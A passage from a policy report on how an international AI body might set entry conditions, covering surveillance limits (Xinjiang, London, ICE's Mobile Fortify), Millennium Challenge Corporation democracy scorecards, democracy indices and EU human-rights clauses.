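The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officers used to enter data into it and published an analysis in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The platform combined information from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and picked out people for investigation. Officers had to investigate residents who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or had any of 51 suspect network tools, including WhatsApp, on their phones. According to a police bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and criminally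 detained another 706. The best evidence dates from 2016 to 2019, so it is unclear how closely today's system resembles this one.

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist that officers compile themselves. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras during a six-month pilot in the south London borough of Croydon, and that officers made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The force plans similar cameras for the West End and Soho. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it can't use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). The system almost immediately deletes the face data of people who do not match, and the force publishes figures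 for each deployment.

The American example is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using in 2025. An agent photographs someone in the street, and the app searches government databases of about 200 million images. The news site 404 Media used leaked emails to reveal the app, then published an internal document stating that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, said ICE officials had told him that agents could trust a match over a birth certificate.

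| Part of the clause | Xinjiang's platform | London's cameras | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies, tracks or rates in bulk | Yes, all three | Yes, it scans every passer-by | Arguable, since agents scan one face at a time |
| A court names the targets in advance | No | No, though courts want some people on the list | No |
| Deletes everyone else's data within a day | No | Yes | No |
| Publishes how many people it scanned | No | Yes | No regular figures known |

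All three would break the clause as it stands. The United States would have the strongest defence, because "in bulk" might not cover a system that scans people individually, but its 15-year storage would still violate the clause. Britain could comply by having judges approve its watchlists. The government has instead promised a law and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A watchdog that reviewed police use afterwards would not satisfy the clause, which requires a court's approval beforehand. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using the cameras until Parliament has legislated. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the oversight commissioner supports the government's plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

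The word "independent" is the difficult one for China. Keeping it would in effect turn the human-rights criterion into a political one, as with Amodei's safeguard on autonomous weapons, but if drafters left it out, Chinese courts could approve whatever the police asked for.

Drafters could avoid this by dropping the court-order requirement and banning something narrower. Unlike London's cameras, the Xinjiang platform kept records on nearly everyone and rated people as suspects for lawful behaviour. A clause against those two practices would allow London's cameras, forbid the platform and require ICE to delete photographs, without anyone having to examine who appoints the judges. It would leave British campaigners dissatisfied, and China would very probably still refuse. But it would apply equally to friends and opponents, which a stricter clause would not if members excused one another from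 it.

### Why checking is harder than for a training run

An agency that monitors large training runs can start by tracking chips and electricity, but facial recognition needs very little of either. A common type of network performs about 25 billion operations to turn one picture into a template, the list of numbers that the software compares with other faces. Making templates for all 470,000 people in Croydon would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, could do that in less than a second. In about nine days, it could make a year's worth of daily templates for every person in China. Finding the faces in hours of video takes more computation, but ordinary servers can do it.

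Some newer surveillance methods need more computing power than older ones. A government that used a large language model to process everyone's private messages might need whole data centres, which other countries could find. But an inspector who confirmed that the chips were running a model rather than training one would still not know whose messages it was processing.

The rest of the equipment also has ordinary uses. The same camera can count cars or follow a dissident, and the same database can hold driving licences or a list of people who attend a particular mosque. Officials could switch off the forbidden function before an inspection and switch it on again afterwards. Unlike a training run, which leaves a large model behind, a search for a face may leave only a line in a log that the police control.

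To check from those logs whether a system tracked only approved suspects, inspectors would have to see who the suspects were and where they had been. A foreign official would hold the sensitive information that the limit was supposed to protect. The London police could reasonably object that sharing it might warn a trafficker or endanger a witness, and the police in Xinjiang could make the same objection with less justification.

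An agency could reduce how much sensitive data its audits expose. Auditors might work on the premises and take away only totals, such as the number of people scanned and the age of the oldest record in the database. They could also add photographs of themselves to a watchlist, walk past the cameras and check whether the system deleted the record on time. The AI auditor that Scher and Thiergart envisage does not exist yet, but it could do more by reading the logs itself. None of these methods would reveal a second system that the government had not declared.

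### What outsiders can observe

Most public knowledge about the Xinjiang platform came from other kinds of evidence. Chinese police forces buy equipment through public tenders, and Human Rights Watch used these to describe the platform in 2018. In 2020 the magazine ChinaFile analysed about 76,000 procurement notices related to surveillance. Tenders record what officials wanted to buy, which may differ from what they got working, and a government that dislikes the attention can stop publishing them.

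Leaked software and exposed databases are also very good evidence, but nobody can predict when they will turn up. Human Rights Watch had specialists reverse-engineer the Xinjiang app, which showed what information officers had to enter. In 2019 a Dutch security researcher, Victor Gevers, found that a Chinese facial-recognition company had left a database open on the internet. It held records on more than 2.5 million people, many of them in Xinjiang, including the places where cameras had detected them.

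Laws and audits are easier to obtain in democracies. Anyone could read Hungary's facial-recognition law as soon as it passed, and the Vienna protester had a legal right to find out about his own case. In China, the most revealing documents on surveillance have mostly come from leaks. An agency that relied on published evidence would therefore find violations in Austria sooner than in Xinjiang, and a naive comparison could make the more open country look worse.

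### How far AI surveillance has spread

That bias affects the best-known count of countries that use AI surveillance, the AI Global Surveillance Index, which Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment published in 2019. He used news reports, company documents and other public sources, and found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries (43 percent). In his 2022 update, he found it in 97 of 179 (54 percent). Part of the increase may come from better reporting.

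In the 2019 edition of Feldstein's index, 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance tools, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Richer countries can afford more technology and their newspapers write about it, which may partly explain the gap. Feldstein also did not try to separate lawful from abusive uses, so a country could be listed for either a traffic-control centre or a system for tracking dissidents. The index is good evidence that a democracy test could not replace a limit on surveillance, but it can't show which governments would meet such a limit.

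Chinese companies supplied 63 of the countries in the 2019 index and American companies 32. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues, counted 201 export deals for facial recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, but found no such pattern in American sales.

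*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same team, provides the best evidence on whether facial recognition helps a government stay in control. It compares almost three million Chinese government contracts with 9,267 protests and other incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. This pattern doesn't establish what the purchases achieved, because the areas with the most unrest also bought the most facial recognition, so the researchers compared how the weather affected protests in different places. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it had a weaker effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

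This is clever and fairly convincing, but not conclusive. Authorities that buy cameras may also tighten control in other ways, and the data on incidents come from news reports, which censors can suppress. The researchers also found that companies released about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning a government contract, including products for commercial customers. If these findings are right, repression and innovation support each other in China, and Beijing would lose some industrial growth as well as political control if it accepted a limit on surveillance.

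Limiting exports might be a more realistic first step than limiting surveillance inside China. Members could agree not to supply systems that rate people for lawful behaviour or keep records of everyone's movements. A sale leaves contracts, equipment and engineers in a second country, where a journalist or an opposition party may find them even if the seller's government discloses nothing. European companies would have to change too, since Amnesty International reported in 2020 that firms from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to Chinese public bodies. An export limit would do almost nothing for the people living under the Xinjiang platform, but China would have less reason to refuse it because it would lose only some business and would not have to reduce surveillance at home.

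## The Millennium Challenge Corporation: using democracy scores to decide who qualifies

A political criterion looks easier to apply than a limit on surveillance because several organisations already score nearly every country's political system each year. GPAI suggested such scores to its members but set no passing mark. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency that gives grants to poorer countries, does set passing marks. The MCC has no members, but countries must qualify for its grants much as they would have to qualify to join an AI body with a democracy test.

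President George W. Bush proposed the Millennium Challenge Corporation in 2002 to reward governments that already ran their countries fairly well, and it opened in 2004. Its main grants, called compacts, last five years and are often worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They pay for things like roads, ports and power lines.

### The pass marks

For more than a decade, MCC relied on scores from Freedom House. Under MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), a country passed the yearly scorecard if it met three conditions:

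- It passed at least 10 of 20 indicators, with at least one in each of three categories: just government, economic freedom and investment in people.
- Freedom House gave it more than 17 of 40 points for political rights, or more than 25 of 60 for civil liberties.
- It scored above the median for countries of similar income on control of corruption.

MCC called the last two conditions "hard hurdles" because a country that missed either one failed even if it passed everything else. MCC's *Political Rights Indicator* says the agency chose the mark of 17 in consultation with Freedom House. A country could pass the democracy hurdle on civil liberties alone. Morocco, where the king holds much of the power, did so and received a second compact in 2015.

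MCC changed the rule in October 2025. Under its *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country must pass 11 of 22 indicators and score above 25 for "personal freedom". It must also pass either control of corruption or a new indicator, "government accountability", which requires a score above 17.

MCC kept the old numbers, 17 and 25, but no longer takes the scores directly from Freedom House. For personal freedom it uses the World Bank's Voice and Accountability index, which combines many sources on elections, free speech and the media. MCC's *Personal Freedom Indicator* gives the conversion:

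personal freedom = 16.16412 × (Voice and Accountability) + 37.23711

The World Bank's index runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, so a country needs more than about −0.76 to pass.

For government accountability, MCC (2025) averages a political score from Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation with a bribery-risk score from TRACE, an anti-bribery business association, after rescaling both. A government can therefore make up for poor elections by keeping bribery down. For example, a country with 4 out of 10 from Bertelsmann would get 10.4 on MCC's scale, which is too low to pass by itself. But if TRACE put the country's bribery risk at 45 out of 100, that would convert to 26.2, and the average of 18.3 would pass.

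### Who passed, and who got money

The board can choose a country that fails the scorecard or reject one that passes, and it did both in its first selection, in 2004. It chose Georgia, which had failed on scores that predated the 2003 Rose Revolution, and rejected Vietnam, which had passed enough indicators but did very badly on political rights. The board has also acted before any score could change, ending Mali's compact after the 2012 coup and suspending a planned compact with Tanzania, worth about $470 million, in 2016 after a disputed election in Zanzibar. Still, the vast majority of countries chosen for compacts had passed, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards*.

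MCC has also changed what its board considers beyond the scorecard. For fiscal 2025, its list of additional information began with the state of democratic and human rights and also included the views of civil society. The fiscal 2026 list omits both and includes critical supply chains and opportunities for American businesses.

MCC has added an "America First lens" to its selection of countries, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). In December 2025 the board chose Ecuador for a compact, according to the Federal Register (2025). Liberia hopes to be next, and its finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). The country met 12 of the 22 indicators, one more than the minimum, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026). That score makes it eligible, but MCC is also studying whether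 a programme there would help the United States obtain critical minerals, and this may well decide whether Liberia gets the money.

The pass marks still keep some governments out. Azerbaijan became a candidate after President Trump waived a restriction on aid to it, but Freedom House gives it 6 points out of 100, so it has almost no chance of passing the personal freedom test.

The Trump administration began to wind down MCC in 2025 but then relented. Congress gave it $830 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $609 million for 2027. Part of MCC's work is now to prepare partner countries to adopt American AI, through digital infrastructure and suitable regulation. A few poor countries already have to pass MCC's democracy test to get this kind of help with AI.

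MCC claims that countries reform in order to qualify, which it calls the "MCC effect". The economists Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher tested this in 2012 by comparing how corruption changed in candidate countries and in other countries. They found a strong effect just after Bush announced the programme, but it seemed to weaken as governments became less sure when they would get money and how much. This fits the EU's experience that conditions work best when the reward is believable, but the study did not measure changes in democracy.

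### How three indices produce their scores

Freedom House asks 25 questions about each country, 10 on political rights and 15 on civil liberties, and awards 0 to 4 points for each. According to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026*, outside analysts propose the scores, advisers and regional specialists check them, and the final scores are decided by consensus. Freedom House can also subtract up to four points if a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a region.

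Freedom House in effect converts the totals for political rights and civil liberties into separate ratings from 1 (best) to 7 and averages them. This average, rather than the overall total, directly determines whether a country is "Free", "Partly Free" or "Not Free". An average of 2.5 or better is Free, and 5.5 or worse is Not Free. MCC's old marks of 17 and 25 required a rating of 4, the middle of this scale.

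V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, uses several thousand experts and aims for at least five on each question that needs judgment. They might rate, on a scale from 0 to 4, how far a government harasses journalists. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem also asks them to rate the same imaginary countries. A statistical model uses these answers, and the ratings of experts who cover several countries, to estimate how strict and reliable each expert is. It then combines the experts' ratings into a score with a margin of error.

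V-Dem's electoral index, from 0 to 1, covers elections, voting rights, free expression and freedom of association. Its liberal index adds a component for courts, individual liberties and checks by the legislature. If E is the electoral index and L is that component, then:

liberal index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

A country with an electoral score (E) of 0.5 and a courts and liberties score (L) of 0.8 gets about 0.42 overall. If its electoral score were zero and L stayed the same, it would get only 0.2.

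V-Dem also sorts countries into four categories. An electoral democracy needs reasonably free and fair multiparty elections and an electoral index above 0.5. A liberal democracy also needs a liberal component above 0.8, access to justice, and predictable enforcement of the law. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of the standard for an electoral democracy, and a closed autocracy does not let voters choose the government in multiparty elections.

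The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company owned by the publisher of *The Economist*, scores countries on 60 indicators in five groups: elections and pluralism, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture, and civil liberties. Most indicators receive 0, 0.5 or 1. The EIU converts each group to a score out of 10, deducts points for serious failings such as unfair national elections, and averages the five scores. Countries above 8 are "full democracies", those above 6 "flawed democracies", those above 4 "hybrid regimes" and the rest "authoritarian". EIU analysts do most of the scoring but also use opinion polls, so citizens' attitudes affect a country's result.

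### Eight applicants and three cut-offs

The table applies these indices to eight possible members of an AI body. The Freedom House scores for the United States, India, Hungary and China come from *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which covers 2025. Those for Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and the UAE come from the previous edition, but none of the four has since changed category or moved by three or more points. The V-Dem categories and EIU scores describe 2024.

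| Applicant | Freedom House (out of 100) | V-Dem | EIU (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 94, Free | Liberal democracy | 8.8, full democracy |
| United States | 81, Free | Liberal democracy | 7.9, flawed democracy |
| Israel | 73, Free | Electoral democracy | 7.8, flawed democracy |
| Hungary | 65, Partly Free | Electoral autocracy | 6.5, flawed democracy |
| India | 62, Partly Free | Electoral autocracy | 7.3, flawed democracy |
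| Singapore | 48, Partly Free | Electoral autocracy | 6.2, flawed democracy |
| UAE | 18, Not Free | Closed autocracy | 3.1, authoritarian |
| China | 9, Not Free | Closed autocracy | 2.1, authoritarian |

Suppose that the founders considered three cut-offs:

- **The top category on all three indices.** Only Taiwan would enter. The EIU's score would keep out the United States.
- **A Freedom House rating of Free.** Taiwan, the United States and Israel would enter.
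- **MCC's old democracy hurdle.** Hungary, India and Singapore would enter as well, leaving out only the UAE and China.

All three rules would exclude China and admit Taiwan. The strictest would also exclude the leading AI power, while the loosest would admit Singapore, where the same party has governed since before independence.

The indices match at the top and bottom of the table but differ in the middle. The EIU rates India well above Hungary, while Freedom House puts it slightly below, and V-Dem counts neither as a democracy. India probably does well with the EIU because its elections are competitive, whereas V-Dem's experts have marked it down heavily over pressure on the press and civil society. Singapore falls into the EIU's "flawed democracy" category partly because it scores well on effective government, which V-Dem's electoral index doesn't measure. If the founders required a "democracy"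 without naming an index, India and its supporters could cite the EIU's rating.

Scores also depend on which territory they cover. Freedom House rates the West Bank and the Gaza Strip separately from Israel, so Israel's score of 73 does not include its treatment of Palestinians there. An AI body that used Israel's score to check for surveillance abuses would miss surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank.

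### The dispute over expert judgment

All three indices rely on people's opinions, and most of them show democracy declining around the world. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng asked whether the experts had just become more pessimistic. They looked at measures that need less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They accepted that some countries had become less democratic, but suggested that constant news about the crisis of democracy might have led experts to score all countries more harshly.

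Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers argued in the same journal that counts of lost elections miss much of what modern autocrats do, such as packing courts or buying up television stations, and that the supposedly objective measures also involve judgment. They tested V-Dem's data and found little evidence that pessimistic experts explained the decline. The political scientist Michael Miller argued that Little and Meng's measures are especially poor at detecting changes within democracies.

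Later evidence from the United States mostly supports the experts. Bright Line Watch, an academic project, had surveyed scholars about American democracy 19 times. Using its data, Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that people who had worked for V-Dem, or who often wrote about American democracy on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than other scholars. This doesn't rule out a mood shared by the whole profession, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues admit that they could not test the theory directly.

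Hungary's April 2026 election offers evidence for both sides. V-Dem had called the country an autocracy, yet Péter Magyar defeated Viktor Orbán, who had been in power for 16 years, which suggests that elections there were more competitive than the label implies. But a popular enough opposition can win an unfair election, and Reporters Without Borders, quoted in Telex's *RSF* (2026), described press freedom under Orbán as deadlocked.

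A general shift in how strictly experts score countries would harm an AI body most if it used a fixed pass mark. If experts everywhere became a little stricter, countries just above the mark would lose their place without having changed anything. MCC avoids this on most indicators by comparing countries with the median, but as the Atlantic Council points out, a country can then improve its score and still fail because others improved more.

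### Countries near the line

A pass mark can give two nearly identical countries opposite results. For example, a country with a Voice and Accountability score of −0.70, which MCC would convert to 25.9, would narrowly pass. The World Bank publishes a margin of error for each estimate. With a fairly typical standard error of 0.13, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the country's true level was below the mark. MCC's board can look more closely at such a country, but an AI body that applied a pass mark automatically could not.

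Categories can be even more arbitrary than scores. Freedom House's *Hungary* gives the country 24 points for political rights and 41 for civil liberties. Three more points for civil liberties would make it Free with a total of 68, while a country with 29 and 43, a total of 72, would be only Partly Free.

The scores are also old by the time the board uses them. When it met in December 2025, the personal freedom scores described 2023. Madagascar's army had overthrown an elected government two months before the meeting, too late to affect those scores. Hungary now has the opposite problem, because the 2026 Freedom House edition covers Orbán's last full year in office.

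An AI body could reduce these problems by setting a lower score for removal than for entry. For example, it might admit countries that score above 70 for two years running and suspend them only if they fall below 60. This would prevent sudden changes in membership over a point or two, but it would also let a declining democracy stay longer.

### Bias, and pressure on the scorers

Governments that fail the test often call the indices Western, and they are right that Western organizations produce them. Freedom House (2025) bases its standards on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but openly assumes that people are freest in liberal democracies. The Chinese government promotes its own system as "whole-process people's democracy" and would not accept a test that favors liberal democracy.

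Favouritism towards allies would be more damaging than an openly stated set of values. In 2016 the political scientist Nils Steiner compared Freedom House's ratings with other indices. He found strong evidence that it had rated American allies too generously before 1988, and weaker and less consistent evidence for later years. In its latest edition, Freedom House lowered the United States' own score by three points. Its funding from the US government, historically an important source, fell sharply in the same period, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*. A ratings organisation that depended on money from a leading member of the AI body would have a conflict of interest when scoring that member.

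Governments already put pressure on scorers when less is at stake. Hungary's media authority, under Orbán, attacked Freedom House for not saying who wrote its country assessments and for using vague sources, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Hungarian Media Authority Criticizes Freedom House Report on Press Freedom in Hungary*. In 2022, two economists advising India's prime minister published a paper criticising all three indices for relying on a few unknown experts. They were concerned partly because such scores feed into the World Bank's indicators, which can influence a country's credit rating. They recommended that the government press the World Bank to demand more openness from the organisations that produce the scores.

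The complaint about secrecy is reasonable, but naming the experts could put them in danger. V-Dem keeps its experts' identities confidential for this reason. An academic in Budapest or Delhi whose rating might cut off the country's supply of advanced chips would face much more pressure than someone filling in a research survey. The body would have to choose between a process that applicants could check and one in which local experts felt safe giving honest ratings.

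The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company, shows how such scores can be manipulated. MCC used its data for years. The bank ended the report in 2021 after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that staff had altered figures for several countries. In the 2018 edition, the changes raised China from 85th to 78th while the bank's leaders were seeking Chinese support for an increase in its capital. The investigators attributed the changes to pressure from senior leaders, including Kristalina Georgieva, who denied it. A good ranking brought governments little more than prestige and some investment, so they would have a much stronger motive to seek changes to a score that controlled entry to an AI agency.

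### Other ways to judge applicants

The members could vote on each applicant, as EU and OECD members do, or appoint a panel of judges and scholars to examine each one. A panel could have taken account of Hungary's election within weeks, and it could publish its reasons for applicants to answer. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's group of constitutional experts, already reviews countries' laws in roughly this way. But governments would fight over who sat on the panel, and a panel can't easily keep its members anonymous.

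The founders could also drop overall scores and test for specific institutions. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. Based on that definition, the founders might require that a country's national government has lost an election and left office at least once in the past twenty years. The United States, India, Hungary, Israel and Taiwan would pass, while Singapore, the UAE and China would fail. Anyone can check these results without an expert, and an applicant would find it hard to call them Western opinion.

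But such a rule is crude. It would have rejected Botswana until 2024, when the party that had governed since independence in 1966 lost and handed over power, although most observers had long considered the country a democracy. It would also have passed Hungary throughout Orbán's rule, because his opponents had lost power to him in 2010.

An AI body would do better to test the institutions its own work depends on. The founders could ask whether a court has ever stopped the police from using a surveillance system, and whether an engineer can legally report a violation to foreign inspectors. Austria could cite a ruling on facial recognition, although it came from a regulator, not a court. The United States would have trouble meeting the second test, since its whistleblower laws do not clearly protect reports to an international agency. A country could fix that with one new law, which is much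 more realistic to ask of an applicant than a ten-point rise in its Freedom House score.

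## Human-rights clauses in EU agreements with developing countries: the charge of selectivity

The European Union writes its human-rights conditions into treaties that the other government also signs, whereas the MCC sets its pass marks alone. Either side may suspend the agreement if the other violates those conditions. An AI body could use the same kind of clause to make respect for human rights a duty of membership. But critics in Africa and Asia have long complained that the EU enforces these clauses against weak states and overlooks abuses by states that are useful to it.

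### The essential-element clause

In 1975 the European Community signed the first Lomé Convention, a trade and aid agreement with 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states. It set no political conditions. Claude Cheysson, the European commissioner for development, told ACP representatives that the development fund was "your money". In 1977 the Community decided to withhold aid from Uganda, where Idi Amin's government was killing its opponents, but no clause in the convention provided for this.

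The revised fourth Lomé Convention, which applied from January 1996, included a human-rights clause. As Moberg explains in *The Condition of Conditionality*, one article makes respect for human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law an "essential element" of the agreement, and another lets a party suspend the agreement if the other side breaches that element. The idea comes from the general law of treaties, which allows a state to suspend a treaty after the other side violates a provision essential to its purpose. Without the clause, a government that tortured prisoners would not have breached an agreement on trade and aid.

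Article 9 of the 2000 Cotonou Agreement kept the essential element, and Article 96 set out the procedure for dealing with a breach. The agreement's successor, the Samoa Agreement of 2023, also has an essential-element clause in Article 9, and its Article 101 allows full or partial suspension, according to ECLJ's *Post-Cotonou Agreement*. ECLJ, a conservative advocacy group, objects that the clause may cover sexual and reproductive health.

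Governments can argue about such things because the agreements have never defined "democratic principles" or said how much repression amounts to a breach. During the Cotonou negotiations, ACP governments strongly opposed the EU's apparent claim that it alone could interpret these terms. The Commission published a detailed explanation of them in 1998, but Moberg found that the EU never referred to it when using the clause.

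Essential-element clauses can also cover technical conditions. In 2005 the parties to the Cotonou Agreement made cooperation against the spread of weapons of mass destruction another essential element. An AI agreement could make the duty to admit inspectors an essential element too.

The text of the Council of the EU's *Article 96* sets out the procedure:

1. The two sides try to settle the matter through political dialogue, except in urgent cases.
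2. If that fails, the side with the complaint supplies its evidence and invites the other to consultations, which must begin within 30 days and last no more than 120.
3. If the consultations produce no acceptable solution, the complaining side may take "appropriate measures". They must be proportionate and should disrupt the agreement as little as possible, with suspension as a last resort.
4. The complaining side must withdraw the measures once the reasons for them no longer apply.

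An African government could legally use this procedure against the EU, for example over the EU's treatment of migrants. None is known to have tried, and a government that depends on European aid has little it could withhold from the EU.

### Burundi, 2015 to 2022

In 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza of Burundi sought a third term, which his opponents considered unconstitutional. The authorities responded to protests with killings and mass arrests. Political dialogue achieved little, so on 8 December the EU opened consultations in Brussels, which the African Union and the UN attended. The EU wanted commitments on nine subjects, including private media, prisoners arrested at protests and allegations of torture.

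On 14 March 2016, the EU's member governments judged Burundi's answers insufficient. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2016/394* (2016) suspended payments that directly benefited the Burundian government. Humanitarian aid continued, and the EU planned another €55 million for health care, nutrition and rural development, which charities and international agencies were expected to spend.

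The decision also set out how Burundi could regain the money. After some progress, the EU could support particular institutions, and after more, it could consider releasing up to €11.5 million for the government's budget. If Burundi met all the commitments, it would regain unrestricted access to a €432 million programme. The government replied that the EU had ignored its "significant progress" and warned that sanctions could worsen violence, according to The EastAfrican's *Burundi links violence to European Union sanctions* (2016).

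Nkurunziza stayed in office until 2020, when the ruling party's candidate, Évariste Ndayishimiye, won the election to succeed him. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2021) recommended lifting the measures, citing the peaceful transition, the return of refugees and a new roadmap of promised reforms. It also listed political prisoners, arbitrary arrests and the ruling party's violent youth wing as continuing problems. The Commission expected lifting the measures to strengthen the EU's position "in relation to other global actors", presumably China and Russia. The member governments lifted them without debate on 8 February 2022, Agence Europe reported.

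Seventeen Burundian groups, many of them in exile, objected in SOS-Torture Burundi's *Joint statement from Burundi’s civil society* (2022). They acknowledged that the government had released four journalists and a prominent activist, but saw no real reform in any of the areas on the 2016 list. A year earlier, Burundi's Supreme Court had announced life sentences for twelve exiled activists it had tried in their absence.

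As Burundi's largest donor, the EU had about as much leverage as it could hope for, but gave it up largely in return for promises. The way it withheld aid is a better model. An AI body could stop sharing computing power with a repressive government but continue to supply the country's hospitals and universities.

### Which countries the EU has called to consultations

Moberg counted 23 decisions to use the clause against ACP states between 1996 and 2014, before the Burundi case. They concerned 13 countries, with 20 cases in Africa, two in Fiji and one in Haiti. Coups and similar seizures of power led to 14 of the cases, and flawed elections or other failures of democracy led to six. Only three, two in Liberia and one in Zimbabwe, were mainly about human-rights violations.

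By then the EU had the right to call more than 140 states to consultations under human-rights clauses, but it had used that right only against African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states. India accepted an essential-element clause in 1994 and has never been called to consultations. Australia refused one in the 1990s and accepted a political declaration instead of a treaty. Van Elsuwege and De Coninck, in a 2023 study for the Green group in the European Parliament, also found few cases, mainly under Cotonou, the EU's agreement with the ACP states. The EU has clearly used the clause against poor states.

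It is harder to establish whether the EU spares states that are useful to it. *EU Aid Conditionality in ACP Countries* (Del Biondo 2011) examines five African countries that held flawed elections without facing Article 96 consultations: Ethiopia, Rwanda, Nigeria, Kenya and Chad. EU observers reported that nobody could have confidence in the results of Nigeria's 2007 elections, but European and Nigerian ministers hardly discussed democracy when they met a year later. In Ethiopia, more than 200 people died in protests after the 2005 election. The EU and other donors suspended budget support that December, then resumed it in another form a year later.

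Del Biondo concludes that security interests tended to outweigh democracy, as critics suspected. She also gives a more sympathetic reason, which is that Ethiopia and Rwanda were reducing poverty quickly and cutting aid could have undone some of that progress. Similarly, ACP governments expect consultations not to harm the fight against poverty, according to ECDPM's *An ACP Perspective and Overview of Article 96 Cases*.

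Her study covers only countries that escaped, so it can't show that they escaped because they were useful. Some useful states did not escape. Niger supplied uranium to French power stations, but the EU opened consultations with it three times. Burundi had thousands of soldiers in the African Union's force in Somalia, and the EU was paying their allowances.

Coups are also easier to act on than gradual repression, because everyone can see when one has happened. Del Biondo cites earlier research that found the EU imposed sanctions after every clear coup in an ACP state, but Moberg cites a count by Johanne Døhlie Saltnes of six coups that did not lead to consultations. The two counts cover different years and may differ on what makes a coup "clear". EU governments can open consultations by majority vote but in practice seek consensus, which gives a member with close ties to the accused government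 a chance to object.

Moberg's own test compares the EU's choices with those of the UN Human Rights Committee, which had sent lists of human-rights questions to 41 ACP states. The EU called 13 states to consultations, and only five of them were among the 41. This is weak evidence of bias because the committee sends such lists to most countries it reviews, including well-governed ones.

A recent case outside the ACP group supports the charge more strongly. In June 2025 the EU's diplomatic service found indications that Israel had breached the human-rights article of its agreement with the EU through its conduct in Gaza. The Commission proposed suspending some trade benefits in September, but the member governments had not approved this by the end of the year.

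### Whether the clauses reduce repression

The best-known statistical study is by Hafner-Burton, who compared 177 states between 1972 and 2002 in *Trading Human Rights* (2005). She called a trade agreement "hard" if one side could withhold benefits over human-rights violations and "soft" if it only mentioned human-rights principles. She measured repression on a five-point scale of killings, torture and political imprisonment, based on Amnesty International's reports. She estimated whether states in an agreement one year were less repressive the next, controlling for earlier repression, democracy, wealth and trade.

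States with hard agreements did somewhat better. According to the model, a state at the worst level of repression had a 47 percent chance of remaining at that level a year later without a hard agreement, and a 40 percent chance with one. Most improvements were by a single level. Ratifying the UN treaties on civil rights and torture made no clear difference.

Hafner-Burton concludes that hard clauses work because they threaten something a government values, but her figures support this less firmly than she suggests. On the model's scale, where a negative number means less repression, the estimated effect was −0.255 for hard agreements and −0.265 for soft ones. The estimate for soft agreements was less precise and so not statistically significant, but it was no smaller. Hard agreements did slightly better on her other measures of repression, though the margins of error still overlapped. The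 study is fair evidence that countries with hard clauses became less repressive, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the threat was the reason.

She also describes cases where the threat seems to have worked. After Rwanda's army killed refugees while clearing a camp in 1995, the Commission withheld reconstruction money until the government agreed to prosecute those responsible. Togo and Fiji made reforms to recover European aid. But according to Moberg's list, the EU opened new consultations with Togo in 2004, and with Fiji in 2007 after another coup.

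*Can human rights conditionality reduce repression?* (Donno and Neureiter, 2018) found that human-rights clauses in the EU's agreements with developing countries were associated with greater political freedom and less physical abuse only where a country depended heavily on EU aid. Enforcement was also more effective in those countries. *Aid Suspensions as Coercive Tools?* found that suspending aid to ACP countries was frequently effective. Burundi fits poorly with both findings, though one failure does not refute a general pattern.

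If Donno and Neureiter are right that the clause works best on poor and dependent states, some of the selectivity results from where the clause is effective. A donor that wanted results would use it mostly on those states, and this would look like bullying even if the donor had no hidden motive. In an AI body, a penalty for mass surveillance might change policy in a country such as Malawi, which relies on donors, but would have very little effect on China, where the police use far more AI.

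### Sovereignty and regional democracy clauses

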